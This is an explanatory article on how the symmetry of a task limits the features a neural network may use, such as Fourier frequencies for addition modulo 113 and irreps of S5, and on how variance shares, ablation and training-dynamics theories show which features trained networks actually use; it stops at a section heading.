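# What a task's symmetry allows a neural network to use, and what the network is found to use

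## Symmetry, features and the difference between allowed and used

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Nobody writes down how the trained network solves its task, so interpretability researchers try to recover its method from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an answer. They describe the method in terms of features, meaning quantities that the network can extract from its input and compute with. For most tasks, researchers do not know beforehand which features to look for. But when a task has a symmetry, meaning that some change to the input alters the right answer in a predictable way, they can use algebra to list the candidates.

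The usual example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A sum that goes past 112 starts again at 0, which mathematicians call addition modulo 113. Moving one of the two inputs forward by an hour moves the answer forward by an hour. The features that fit this symmetry are waves that rise and fall a whole number of times around the clock face, and there are 56 possible frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on this task and found that it relied on waves of this kind, but at only five of the 56 frequencies.

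### Groups, representations and irreps

A group is a set of transformations that one can carry out in sequence and undo. The turns of the 113-hour clock form a group with 113 elements. A turn of 5 hours followed by a turn of 110 hours is a turn of 2 hours, and turning back undoes any turn. The shuffles of five objects form another group, called S5, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements. In S5, the order of the shuffles matters. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from doing those swaps in reverse order.

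Neural networks work by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, so a group is easiest for a network to use when its elements are written as matrices. A representation assigns each element a square matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For a clock turn of x hours, one choice is the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle θ = 2πkx/113, with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of full rotations the plane makes as x runs once through the clock. For a shuffle of five objects, the obvious choice is the 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that rearranges a list of five numbers in the same way.

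The representation given by those 5 × 5 matrices splits into two smaller ones. If all five numbers in the list are equal, no shuffle changes the list, and if they add up to zero, they still add up to zero after any shuffle. Each shuffle therefore acts separately on the numbers' common level, as a 1 × 1 matrix, and on their differences, as a 4 × 4 matrix. The 4 × 4 representation does not split again. A representation that does not split is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group is a sum of irreps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) starts from this theorem in its study of networks that multiply group elements. Each finite group has a fixed, finite set of irreps, and the list of candidate features comes from that set.

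Some irreps carry more information than others. The 1 × 1 piece above is the trivial irrep, which gives every shuffle the number 1. It carries no information, so researchers usually leave it out. S5 also has a sign irrep, which gives a shuffle +1 if it is made of an even number of swaps and −1 if it is made of an odd number. A network that used only the sign irrep could tell the 60 even shuffles from the 60 odd ones, but could not tell one even shuffle from another. A faithful irrep gives every element of the group a different matrix.

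A quick way to test whether an irrep is faithful is to add up the diagonal entries of each matrix. Chughtai and colleagues prove that in a d-dimensional irrep this sum reaches d only for the matrix that leaves everything in place. The irrep is therefore faithful if the sum reaches d only for the group element that does nothing. The table of these sums in Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S5* shows that five of the seven irreps of S5 are faithful. On a clock, a frequency is faithful if it shares no factor greater than 1 with the number of hours. Frequency 2 is not faithful on a 12-hour clock, where it gives 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock the same rotation, but 113 is prime, so all 56 frequencies of a 113-hour clock are faithful.

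### Equivariance

A function is equivariant if transforming its input gives the same result as transforming its output. For example, if twelve numbers are written around a clock face, replacing each with the average of itself and its two neighbours is equivariant, because rotating the numbers before or after averaging gives the same result. Designers of an equivariant network build this property into its layers. The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 had no such constraint and developed its waves from examples alone.

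An equivariant linear layer sends the part of its input that belongs to one type of irrep only to the part of its output of the same type, a standard result that *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) recounts. For example, the averaging on the clock face turns a wave of frequency 1 into another wave of frequency 1, at 91% of its height. It turns a wave of frequency 4 into zero, because any three neighbouring values of that wave add up to zero. A different averaging rule with the same symmetry would have kept frequency 4. The symmetry keeps the frequencies separate, but which of them survive depends on the weights in the rule, and in a trained network, training sets those weights.

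### Counting the candidates

The size of the list follows from a formula: the squares of the dimensions of a group's irreps add up to the number of elements in the group. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses the formula to describe this setting.

To see where the squares come from, write down one number for every shuffle in S5. Such a list of 120 numbers is a point in a space of 120 dimensions, and one column of a network's embedding (the table that turns each possible input into numbers) is a list of this kind. Now take an irrep of dimension d. Its matrices have d² entries, and each entry, read off across all 120 shuffles, is again a list of 120 numbers. A classical result says that lists from different irreps are at right angles to each other and that together they fill the space. Each irrep therefore owns a block of d² dimensions, and the blocks have to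 add up to 120. They do:

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Size of block | Share of the 120 dimensions | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0.8% | no |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 0.8% | no |
| Standard | 4 | 16 | 13.3% | yes |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 16 | 13.3% | yes |
| Five-dimensional, first | 5 | 25 | 20.8% | yes |
| Five-dimensional, second | 5 | 25 | 20.8% | yes |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 36 | 30.0% | yes |

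The formula assumes that the matrices may contain complex numbers. This makes no difference for S5, since all seven of its irreps can be written with real numbers, but it changes the count for the clock. With complex numbers, every irrep of the 113-hour clock has dimension 1, so there must be 113 of them, including the trivial one. Frequency 99 has the same cosine wave as frequency 14, since 99 = 113 − 14, and the same sine wave turned upside down. With real numbers, the two merge into a single irrep, the rotation described earlier. The 112 nontrivial complex irreps pair off in this way into 56 real ones.

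The real blocks still span the whole space. The four entries of a rotation matrix contain only two different waves, a cosine and a sine, so each frequency accounts for two dimensions. With one more dimension for the constant, the total is 1 + 56 × 2 = 113. The networks discussed here have real weights, so "frequency" means the merged pair, and addition modulo 113 has 56 frequencies. A clock with an odd number n of hours has (n − 1)/2 frequencies, while one with an even number also has an extra wave that flips between +1 and −1 at every hour.

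### Permitted, present, used and sufficient

Permitted features are those that a symmetry argument allows a network to use. For addition modulo 113, these are the 56 frequencies, and experiments on a particular network cannot change that number. Present features are the permitted features that a researcher can detect in a trained network's weights or activations. Used features are the present features whose removal or alteration changes the network's output. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, six frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding, but only five played a significant part in later layers. The sixth was present, but the network apparently did little with it.

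A sufficient set is a set of features that is enough to solve the task. Sufficiency is a property of the task, and a network may use more features than it needs. For the 113-hour clock, a single frequency is sufficient. The network could give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other, but the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere, so a network can benefit from using several even though one is sufficient. For other groups, the sum of the diagonal entries replaces the cosine, and Chughtai and colleagues show that one faithful irrep is again enough.

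Looseness is how far the permitted set exceeds the used set, and it can be measured by counting either irreps or dimensions. On the clock, the network uses 5 of the 56 nontrivial irreps and 10 of the 112 nontrivial dimensions. Both are 9%, because all frequencies have the same number of dimensions. On S5 the two measures can differ widely. A network that used the sign and standard irreps would use two of the six nontrivial irreps (33%) but only 17 of the 119 nontrivial dimensions (14%). A network that used only the six-dimensional irrep would use one of the six irreps (17%) but 30% of the dimensions. The bound is looser for the second network if we count irreps but for the first if we count dimensions, so a figure for looseness means little without its unit.

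Neither figure measures how much of the network is used. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and compared a standard training rule with one that equalises the learning signal across neurons. The networks learned the same wave-based method under both rules. By a measure of how evenly the outgoing weights are spread, networks trained with the standard rule used about 154 of their 256 neurons, and those trained with the modified rule used about 254.

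### Measuring presence: the share of variance

Because the blocks fill the whole space, we can split any embedding into them and measure the share of its variance (its total squared size after subtracting the mean) in each. Pure noise also decomposes into irreps, so finding some of every irrep in a network is not evidence that it has learned the group.

The test is whether a block holds more of the variance than it would by chance. Chughtai and colleagues point out that in an untrained network with random weights, the fraction of the variance in an irrep of dimension d is about d² divided by the size of the group. On S5, finding 30% of the variance in the six-dimensional block is therefore what one would expect by chance, while 7% in the sign block would be more than eight times the chance level.

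The method is older than its use on networks. Diaconis (1989), in *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data*, applied it to an association's election in which 5,738 people ranked five candidates. Five names can be ordered in 120 ways, so the result is a list of 120 vote counts. Diaconis and Eriksson (2004), in *Markov Bases for Noncommutative Fourier Analysis of Ranked Data*, give figures for the same ballots that show how uneven the split between irreps can be. Without the trivial block, which records only the turnout, one of the five-dimensional irreps holds 53% of the remainder, where its proportional share would be 21%. The six-dimensional irrep holds 9%, against a proportional share of 30%. The 53% block reflects preferences for pairs of candidates. The association was split into two hostile camps, and voters tended to put both candidates of one camp at the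 top.

Whether a result exceeds chance depends on the model of chance. Diaconis and Eriksson generated random elections in which each candidate came first, second and so on exactly as often as in the real one. Under a model in which those placings account for all the structure, the squared length of the large block averaged 16, and the real value of 459 was far outside the range. Under a second model, in which every possible table of votes with the same placings was equally likely, the average was 511 and the real election looked ordinary. For networks, the untrained weights are a natural baseline, but a share above that baseline shows only that training put something there.

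The amount of variance a feature explains in a network's representations does not show that the feature matters to the output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes this variance from the feature's computational role, which is what the feature contributes to the output once the network has computed it. *Representation biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple network to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both were equally part of the task, but in the network's last internal layer the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

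Much the same is true of probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. A probe can succeed by detecting something only correlated with the property, and even when the property is present, later layers may never use it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns.

### Measuring use: ablation

To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene on the network. Ablation means removing a component or direction from the network and measuring the change in its output or in its loss, the number that training reduces. To ablate an irrep, the researcher splits the activations at some layer into blocks, sets one block to zero, runs the rest of the network as before, and compares the loss with and without the block.

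The test also works in reverse. The researcher keeps only the features the network is thought to use and removes all the others. If performance does not drop, the network did not need the removed features. Removing a feature the network relies on does lower performance, but deleting anything at all might do some damage, so a comparison is needed here too. Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, removes the information that a probe has found and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Its control, as described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removes the same number of directions chosen at random. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe reads a property does not necessarily show how much the task depends on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from this result.

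A clock with seven hours is small enough to work through by hand. It has three frequencies, and since seven is prime, any one of them is sufficient. Suppose a network gives each candidate answer c the score 3 cos(2πd/7) + cos(4πd/7), where d = a + b − c. It then uses frequencies 1 and 2 and ignores frequency 3. Frequency 1 holds 90% of the variance in the scores and frequency 2 holds 10%, where chance would give each of the three 33%. The network turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Ablation gives the following:

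| Removed | Lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one | Probability of the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.35 | 83% | 100% |
| Frequency 3 | 2.35 | 83% | 100% |
| Frequency 2 | 1.13 | 59% | 100% |
| Frequency 1 | 0.38 | 31% | 100% |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 0 | 14% | chance |

Removing frequency 2 reduces the correct answer's lead by more than half, yet someone who looked only at variance would probably dismiss this frequency because its variance is well below its chance level. Accuracy alone is even more misleading, because the network still gets every sum right when either frequency is removed, which suggests that it uses neither. The loss changes with each removal because it depends on the probability of the correct answer. Only removing both frequencies together shows that the network has nothing else to rely on.

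So an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence when the features can stand in for one another, and on a prime clock they always can. An ablation that does change something shows that the output depends on a component, but not what information the component carries. Activation patching replaces part of the activation with the value it takes on another input, and Levine gives it as an example of the kind of intervention needed to support a claim of use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes patching experiments on image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the objects' activations flipped the network's answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from the objects' activations with high accuracy, but patching them had no effect.

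## What symmetry theorems prove about a network's features

The blocks of a finite group's irreps together span the whole space, so the statement "the weights are made of irreps" is true of any weights. For addition modulo 113, it would be true of 113 random digits.

The statement becomes a finding only when it is narrower, for example that few irreps appear in the whole network, or that each neuron uses a single irrep. Neither of these implies the other, because a network could use all 56 frequencies with one per neuron, or only five frequencies that every neuron mixes. Both would be surprising in random weights, where any given frequency accounts for less than 2% of a neuron's variance on average.

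Symmetry restricts how frequencies combine. A network that adds on the 113-hour clock scores every candidate answer c for every pair of inputs a and b, giving a table of 113³ = 1,442,897 scores. If the scores share the task's symmetry exactly, moving either input and the candidate answer forward by an hour leaves the score unchanged. The score then depends only on a + b − c, so 113 numbers determine the whole table. A wave of frequency 3 in a can enter the scores only together with waves of frequency 3 in b and c. The scores can still use any subset of the 56 frequencies.

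### When invariance forces each neuron onto one irrep

For some networks, symmetry also determines what a single neuron can look like. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves this for invariant networks with complex weights, where invariant means that the output doesn't change when the input is transformed. The input is a whole pattern on the group, such as the brightness of 113 lamps around the clock face, and the output must stay the same however far we rotate the pattern.

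A network with a single neuron multiplies the brightness at each hour x by a weight w(x), adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Rotating the pattern by an hour has the same effect as rotating the weights by an hour the other way. Since rotating the pattern never changes the output, the rotated weights must compute the same function as the original ones.

Now comes the main premise: if two sets of weights have the same length and compute the same function, they differ only by a phase, which is a complex number of size 1. Each weight is then the same phase u times its neighbour. After 113 steps around the clock we are back at the first weight, so u multiplied by itself 113 times must equal 1. The only such numbers are u = e^(2πik/113) for whole numbers k. The weights w(0), w(0)u, w(0)u² and so on are a wave of frequency k, and no other frequency can be mixed in. (If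 k is 0, the weights are constant.)

For other groups, a neuron's weights are square matrices, one matrix W(g) for each element g. A unitary matrix ρ(g), the complex counterpart of a rotation, replaces the phase. Transforming by one element and then another must give the same result as transforming by their combination, so one would expect the matrices ρ(g) to multiply in the same way as the group elements. To prove this, Marchetti and colleagues must also assume that the neuron's weight matrices span the space of all matrices of their size. On the clock, this assumption only means that the weights are not all zero. It also ensures that ρ does not split into smaller representations. The weights are then an irrep "up to a linear map", meaning that W(g) = W′ρ(g)⁻¹, where W′ is one fixed matrix for the whole neuron.

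Invariance alone allows every neuron to carry the same frequency. To prove that the full Fourier transform appears, with every irrep present, Marchetti and colleagues also assume that the weights are orthonormal up to an overall scale. On the clock, this means 113 neurons whose weight lists all have the same norm and are at right angles to one another. Two neurons with the same frequency would have proportional lists, which are not at right angles, so the 113 neurons must carry 113 different complex frequencies. Only 113 exist, so all of them appear.

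In the same paper's experiments, Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on random patterns paired with transformed copies, then recovered the group's whole multiplication table from the weights. They did this for a six-hour clock, three independent on/off switches, and the symmetries of a triangle. However, the training objective also penalized weights that were not orthonormal, so the full set of irreps in these networks is not evidence that training for invariance alone produces the full set.

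The theorem does not cover the transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Shifting that network's inputs shifts its answer, so it is not invariant in the required sense. Its weights are also real, which changes the argument. The only real numbers of size 1 are +1 and −1, so a single real neuron that met the same premises on a 113-hour clock could only have constant weights. A network with real weights needs at least two neurons per frequency, one for the cosine and one for the sine, whose squared outputs have a sum that rotation does not change. Marchetti and colleagues leave the theory for real weights open, and they do not know whether attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, fits their main premise. For deep networks, their result covers only the first layer.

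### Multiplying group elements with matrices and traces

For networks that combine two group elements, the theorem we have is about an algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues describe how a network could combine elements a and b of any finite group, using a single representation ρ:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them. Because ρ is a representation, the product is ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer.
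3. For each candidate answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹), the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the trace, is the score of c.

On the clock, the score in step 3 is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), twice the earlier cosine score. For the shuffles in S5, one can find the score from the four-dimensional standard irrep by counting. The trace of a shuffle's 5 × 5 matrix is the number of objects that the shuffle leaves in place. The standard irrep is this matrix with the trivial part removed, so its trace is one less. The score of c is therefore the number of objects that ab and c put in the same position, minus one. The correct answer scores 4. The nearest wrong answers differ from it by one swap and score 2.

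The embedding can carry out step 1, and a single linear layer can carry out step 3. The trace of a product of two matrices is a sum of products of their entries, so for each c the layer only needs to compute a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), with weights taken from ρ(c⁻¹).

Step 2 is harder, because a layer multiplies activations by fixed weights and not by one another. Chughtai and colleagues work out how neurons get around this for the sign irrep, where the matrices are the single numbers s and t, each +1 or −1. Their neurons use the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Four of them are enough:

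ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

If s and t are equal, the first two terms add up to 2 and the other two are zero. If they differ, the last two terms give −2. Larger matrices need more neurons. If neurons square their input instead, two of them can multiply any two numbers, since (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st.

### Why one faithful irrep suffices

The proof that the algorithm gives correct answers relies on the same fact as the quick test for faithfulness. In a d-dimensional real representation of a finite group, only the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place, has trace d. We can choose coordinates in which all the representation's matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths, and changing coordinates does not alter the trace. Every column of an orthogonal matrix has length 1, so no diagonal entry can exceed 1 and the trace is at most d.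 The trace equals d only if every diagonal entry is 1. The other entries must then be 0 for each column to have length 1, so the matrix is the identity.

The correct answer, ab, always reaches this maximum, because undoing ab after doing it leaves everything in place. Another candidate c can tie only if ρ gives c and ab the same matrix. A faithful irrep gives different elements different matrices, so the correct answer alone has the highest score for every pair of inputs.

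An irrep that is not faithful gives some wrong answers the same top score as the correct one. With the sign irrep of S5, 59 other shuffles tie with the correct answer. Adding the scores of several such irreps can remove the ties, because the sum reaches its maximum only where every one of them does. On a 12-hour clock, frequency 3 gives the same score to hours that are four apart, and frequency 4 gives the same score to hours that are three apart. No two different hours are separated by a multiple of both three and four, so the two frequencies together leave no ties.

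For this algorithm, a set of irreps is sufficient exactly when any two different group elements have different matrices in at least one irrep in the set. On the 113-hour clock, each of the 56 frequencies is faithful, so all 2⁵⁶ − 1 non-empty sets of frequencies (about 72 quadrillion) are sufficient. On S5, 62 of the 63 non-empty sets of nontrivial irreps are sufficient, and the only exception is the sign irrep on its own. Levine notes that the algorithm's correctness is a theorem, but that researchers had to look inside trained networks to learn that they implement it and which irreps they use.

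### Why several frequencies are better than one

Correctness only requires the right answer to have the highest score, but training also depends on how far that score is above the others. Suppose a network uses a single frequency k, so that a candidate off by d hours scores cos(2πkd/113). As d runs through the wrong answers, kd modulo 113 takes every value from 1 to 112. So for any choice of k, some wrong answer has kd equal to 1 modulo 113 and scores cos(2π/113), which is only about 0.0015 below the right answer's score of 1.

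A second frequency puts the near-ties in different places. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with frequencies from their transformer. An answer that is off by 8 hours scores 0.998 on frequency 14 but −0.990 on frequency 35, so adding the two waves removes this near-tie. An answer that is off by 16 hours scores above 0.96 on both, so the network needs more frequencies to separate it from the correct answer.

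When all 56 frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer leads every wrong answer by the same margin. The correct answer scores 56. For a wrong answer, the cosines of all 113 complex frequencies sum to zero. That total is 1, from the trivial irrep, plus twice the sum over the 56 real frequencies, so the 56 cosines sum to −0.5. The margin is therefore 56.5, or about 1.01 per frequency.

The table compares these cases with the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' transformer used. The last two columns give the height the waves would need for a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, that transformer's loss on sums outside its training data. All the waves in a row have the same height, which need not be true in the transformer.

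| Frequencies | Score of the correct answer | Best wrong score | Lead | Height needed per wave | Total height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 10,300 | 10,300 |
| 14 and 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 | 358 | 715 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 6.8 | 34 |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 56.5 | 0.35 | 20 |

A network could increase its lead by making a single wave taller, but that needs larger weights, and researchers usually train these networks with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Using several frequencies gives the same lead with much smaller weights overall, so training favours using more than one.

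The equal mix of all 56 frequencies is the best possible by this measure. For any one frequency, the scores of the 112 wrong answers add up to −1, so their average is −1/112, and the correct answer leads this average by 1 + 1/112, or about 1.01. Per unit of total height, this lead over the average is the same for any mix of frequencies. The best wrong answer scores at least as much as the average one, so the correct answer leads it by at most 1.01, and by that much only if all the wrong answers tie. They tie only when every frequency has equal weight. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) contains a related proof that a network with one layer of squaring neurons has at least one neuron for every frequency if its weights give the largest possible lead for their size.

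However, most of the gain comes early. Going from one frequency to five cuts the total height about 300-fold, while going from five to 56 does not even halve it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this. Suppose we pick m frequencies at random on a clock with n hours and give them equal weight. With probability at least p, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

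m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For the 113-hour clock, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving a comfortable lead, above 0.6, though the largest possible lead requires all the frequencies. The number of frequencies needed for a given lead per frequency depends on the number of hours, n, only through its logarithm, so a clock with ten times as many hours needs just two more.

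Where a network falls between these extremes depends on the penalty for using another frequency. Total height only roughly measures this penalty, which depends on how many neurons each frequency occupies, how strong the weight decay is and how the layers fit together. None of this follows from the symmetry of addition. When Sager and colleagues changed only the learning rule on their 31-hour clock, the networks spread their dependence over more frequencies.

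### When a network can fall outside the permitted set

The upper limit also rests on premises, one of which is that the symmetry is exact. If we changed a single entry in the addition table, so that 5 + 7 equalled 3, a network that learned the exception could no longer have scores that depend only on a + b − c. It would have to combine waves of different frequencies, which the symmetry argument rules out. Marchetti and colleagues show that their result tolerates only small deviations. For 113 hours and exactly orthonormal weights, a rotation may change each neuron's weights by a phase plus an error of up to about 0.6% of their length. Even then, they guarantee only that one can still read the multiplication table off the weights, not that the weights are exact waves.

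An exact symmetry in the task does not guarantee one in the network. To get every sum right, a network only has to give the correct answer the highest score, and the margin may vary from one pair of numbers to another. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, a sum of five waves in a + b − c accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores. The remaining 5% could include combinations that the symmetry does not permit.

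Incomplete training data weakens the argument further. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and Chughtai and colleagues on 40% of the multiplication table. Moving a training pair forward by an hour can produce a pair outside the training data, so the data do not have the full symmetry of addition. A network could fit the 3,800 or so training pairs perfectly and give arbitrary answers to the other 8,900. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the network trains on the complete table. It proves that, under this assumption and with squaring neurons, training drives each neuron to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, which on the clock is the same real frequency).

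Memorisation is the clearest case of a network outside the permitted set. For roughly its first 1,400 passes through the training data, Nanda and colleagues' transformer memorised the training pairs while its loss on other pairs stayed high. Removing the five frequencies it would later rely on did not stop the training loss from falling during this phase. Nanda and colleagues expect a memorised table to be spread across the whole range of frequencies, since each pair's answer is memorised independently of its neighbour's. A memorising network's weights are still a sum of irreps, like any others, but it does not combine them according to the symmetry of addition.

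## Theories of which permitted features training selects

On the 113-hour clock, about 72 quadrillion sets of frequencies can solve the task. To predict which set a network will learn, we have to consider how it is trained. Researchers who have done this predict anywhere from a handful of frequencies to all 56. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the loss, the penalty on large weights, the starting weights and the number of neurons.

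### The network with the largest margin

One approach is to assume that training finds the best possible network by some measure, then work out what that network looks like. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* uses the margin, the smallest lead of the correct answer over the highest-scoring wrong one across all pairs of inputs, with the total size of the weights held fixed. An earlier theorem justifies this choice. As a penalty on the size of the weights shrinks toward zero, the margin of the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible value.

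The paper applies this to a network with one layer of squaring neurons, trained on the complete addition table for a clock with n hours, where n is prime. With at least 4(n − 1) neurons (448 for 113 hours), every network with the largest margin has a single frequency in each neuron and at least one neuron for each frequency. Other networks also get every sum right, including some whose neurons mix many frequencies, but their margins are smaller. The theory therefore predicts that the trained network will use every permitted frequency.

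This prediction depends on how we measure the size of the weights. The paper adds up the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squared lengths. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight, because the neuron squares a sum of input weights and multiplies the result by an output weight. With cubes, the penalty is also multiplied by eight, so large and small neurons give the same output per unit of penalty. With squares, the penalty is multiplied by only four, so one large neuron gives more output than several small ones with the same total penalty.

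A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every frequency takes the same number of neurons, all of the same size. Per unit of total height, the full set of 56 frequencies gives a lead of 1.01, and the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer give 0.48. With cubes, the total height that a network can afford is the same for any number of frequencies, so the full set is about twice as good. With squares, the affordable height shrinks with the square root of the number of frequencies. The lead is then proportional to 1.01/√56 = 0.13 for the full set and 0.48/√5 = 0.22 for the five, so the five frequencies are better by about 60%. Five need not be the best number, but the full-set theorem clearly does not carry over to squaring neurons with ordinary weight decay. (For one layer of ReLU neurons, doubling the weights makes the output four times as large, which ordinary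 weight decay matches.)

The paper's experiments agree with the theorem where its assumptions hold. Squaring networks trained with the cubed penalty had neurons with almost perfectly pure frequencies, and all frequencies were present. In ReLU networks trained with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency held around 90% of a typical neuron's power.

For other groups with real irreps, the network with the largest margin uses the full set of irreps if a certain sum is negative for every group element except the identity. The sum adds up the traces of the nontrivial irreps, each multiplied by the irrep's dimension to the power 1.5. The symmetric groups up to S5 meet this condition, though S5 does so narrowly. For a permutation that cycles all five objects, the sum is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.7 = −0.3. The proof also requires 2d³ neurons for an irrep of dimension d, which on S5 means two neurons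 for the sign irrep, 432 for the six-dimensional one and 1,190 in total. In groups that fail the condition, the best network may use only some of the irreps.

All of this describes the best network. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and it may stop at a different network.

### How one irrep takes over a neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual neurons through training to find out where gradient descent stops. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table of addition modulo 23. Each neuron started with a random mixture of frequencies and ended with only one, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

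In their later paper on arbitrary finite groups, He and colleagues explain this collapse with a quantity called the energy. Their network has squaring neurons, each with three lists of weights, for the left input, the right input and the answer. During the first stage of training, they hold the length of each list fixed and keep the network's scores close to zero. Near zero, the loss is almost linear in the scores, and lowering it means raising the correct answer's score relative to the average score. Each neuron contributes separately to that difference, so what one neuron learns does not depend on what the others have learned.

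A neuron's energy measures this contribution. On a clock, let A, B and C be the amplitudes of frequency k in the neuron's three lists. Frequency k adds A × B × C × cos(m) to the energy, where the mismatch m is the difference between the phase of the answer's wave and the sum of the phases of the input waves. For other groups, the amplitudes and phases become d × d matrices of coefficients, and the energy is

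E = Σ d · trace(C\*BA),

where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps and C\* is the transpose of C with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Training changes the weights in the direction that raises the energy fastest while keeping the lengths fixed.

The energy is largest when a neuron has only one frequency, because the fixed length limits the sum of the squared amplitudes, while the energy is a sum of products of three amplitudes. Suppose the three lists have the same amplitudes and their phases match. A neuron with amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6 at two frequencies has a squared length of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and an energy of 0.8³ + 0.6³ = 0.728. A neuron with amplitude 1 at a single frequency has the same length but an energy of 1.

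Under the same two simplifications, the amplitude α of a frequency changes at the rate α(α − E), ignoring constants. The first term comes from the energy, and the second keeps the length fixed. In the example, the amplitude of 0.8 grows at a relative rate of 0.8 − 0.728 = 0.072, while the amplitude of 0.6 shrinks at a relative rate of 0.128. The gap keeps widening, so the frequency with the largest starting amplitude always comes to dominate.

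He and colleagues prove this for Abelian groups (those in which the order in which elements are combined does not matter, such as clocks) with no nontrivial self-conjugate irreps. An irrep is self-conjugate if taking the complex conjugate of its matrices gives the same irrep. For clocks with an odd number of hours, only the trivial irrep is self-conjugate. In their modular-addition paper, He and colleagues show that when the phases do not match at the start, the winning frequency is the one that combines a large starting amplitude with a small phase mismatch. They call this a lottery because the random starting weights decide the outcome.

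For an irrep of dimension d, the neuron's three coefficient matrices each end up with rank one, so all the rows of each matrix are multiples of a single row. In the six-dimensional irrep of S5, this leaves 11 free numbers in a matrix with 36 entries. The answer's matrix C also becomes proportional to the product BA, the matrix version of matching phases.

The collapse to one irrep (with its conjugate) and rank one holds for every finite group and almost every random start. To prove this, He and colleagues classify all the states in which a neuron could stop changing. Some of the unwanted states are reachable only from starting points with probability zero. The others are saddle points, where some small change would still raise the energy, and a randomly started neuron almost never stops at one. In an experiment on a group of 21 elements with irreps of dimensions 1 and 3, each of the 20 strongest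 neurons kept a single conjugate pair, and the matrices approached rank one.

### Equal shares on a clock

Each neuron keeps one frequency, so the number of frequencies in the network depends on how often different neurons settle on the same one. For Abelian groups without nontrivial self-conjugate irreps, He and colleagues prove that a neuron with uniformly random starting weights is equally likely to end with any nontrivial irrep. As the number of neurons approaches infinity, each of these irreps therefore gets an equal share of the neurons. The network then uses everything the symmetry permits, so the upper bound is tight.

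A network with a finite number of neurons can miss some frequencies by chance. For a 113-hour clock, if each neuron independently learned one of the 56 frequencies at random, a network with 100 neurons would miss about nine of them on average. A network with 512 neurons would learn all 56 in more than 99% of runs.

The resulting network also has a flaw if both inputs share one list of weights, as they do in the analysis of Abelian groups. Squaring the sum of the two input waves gives a wave that depends on a + b, and two waves half as strong that depend on 2a and 2b. Summed over many neurons with evenly spread phases, the scores are proportional to 2 for the answer a + b, 1 for each of 2a and 2b, and 0 for everything else. For 5 + 9 on a 23-hour clock, the correct answer, 14, scores highest at 2, while 10 and 18 score 1. The two smaller peaks don't share the symmetry of addition, because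 moving a forward by an hour moves 2a by two hours. These peaks combine frequency 2k in an input with frequency k in the answer. The symmetry argument rules out that combination, so a network can use every permitted frequency and still compute something outside the permitted set.

### Why symmetry fixes the odds but not the outcome

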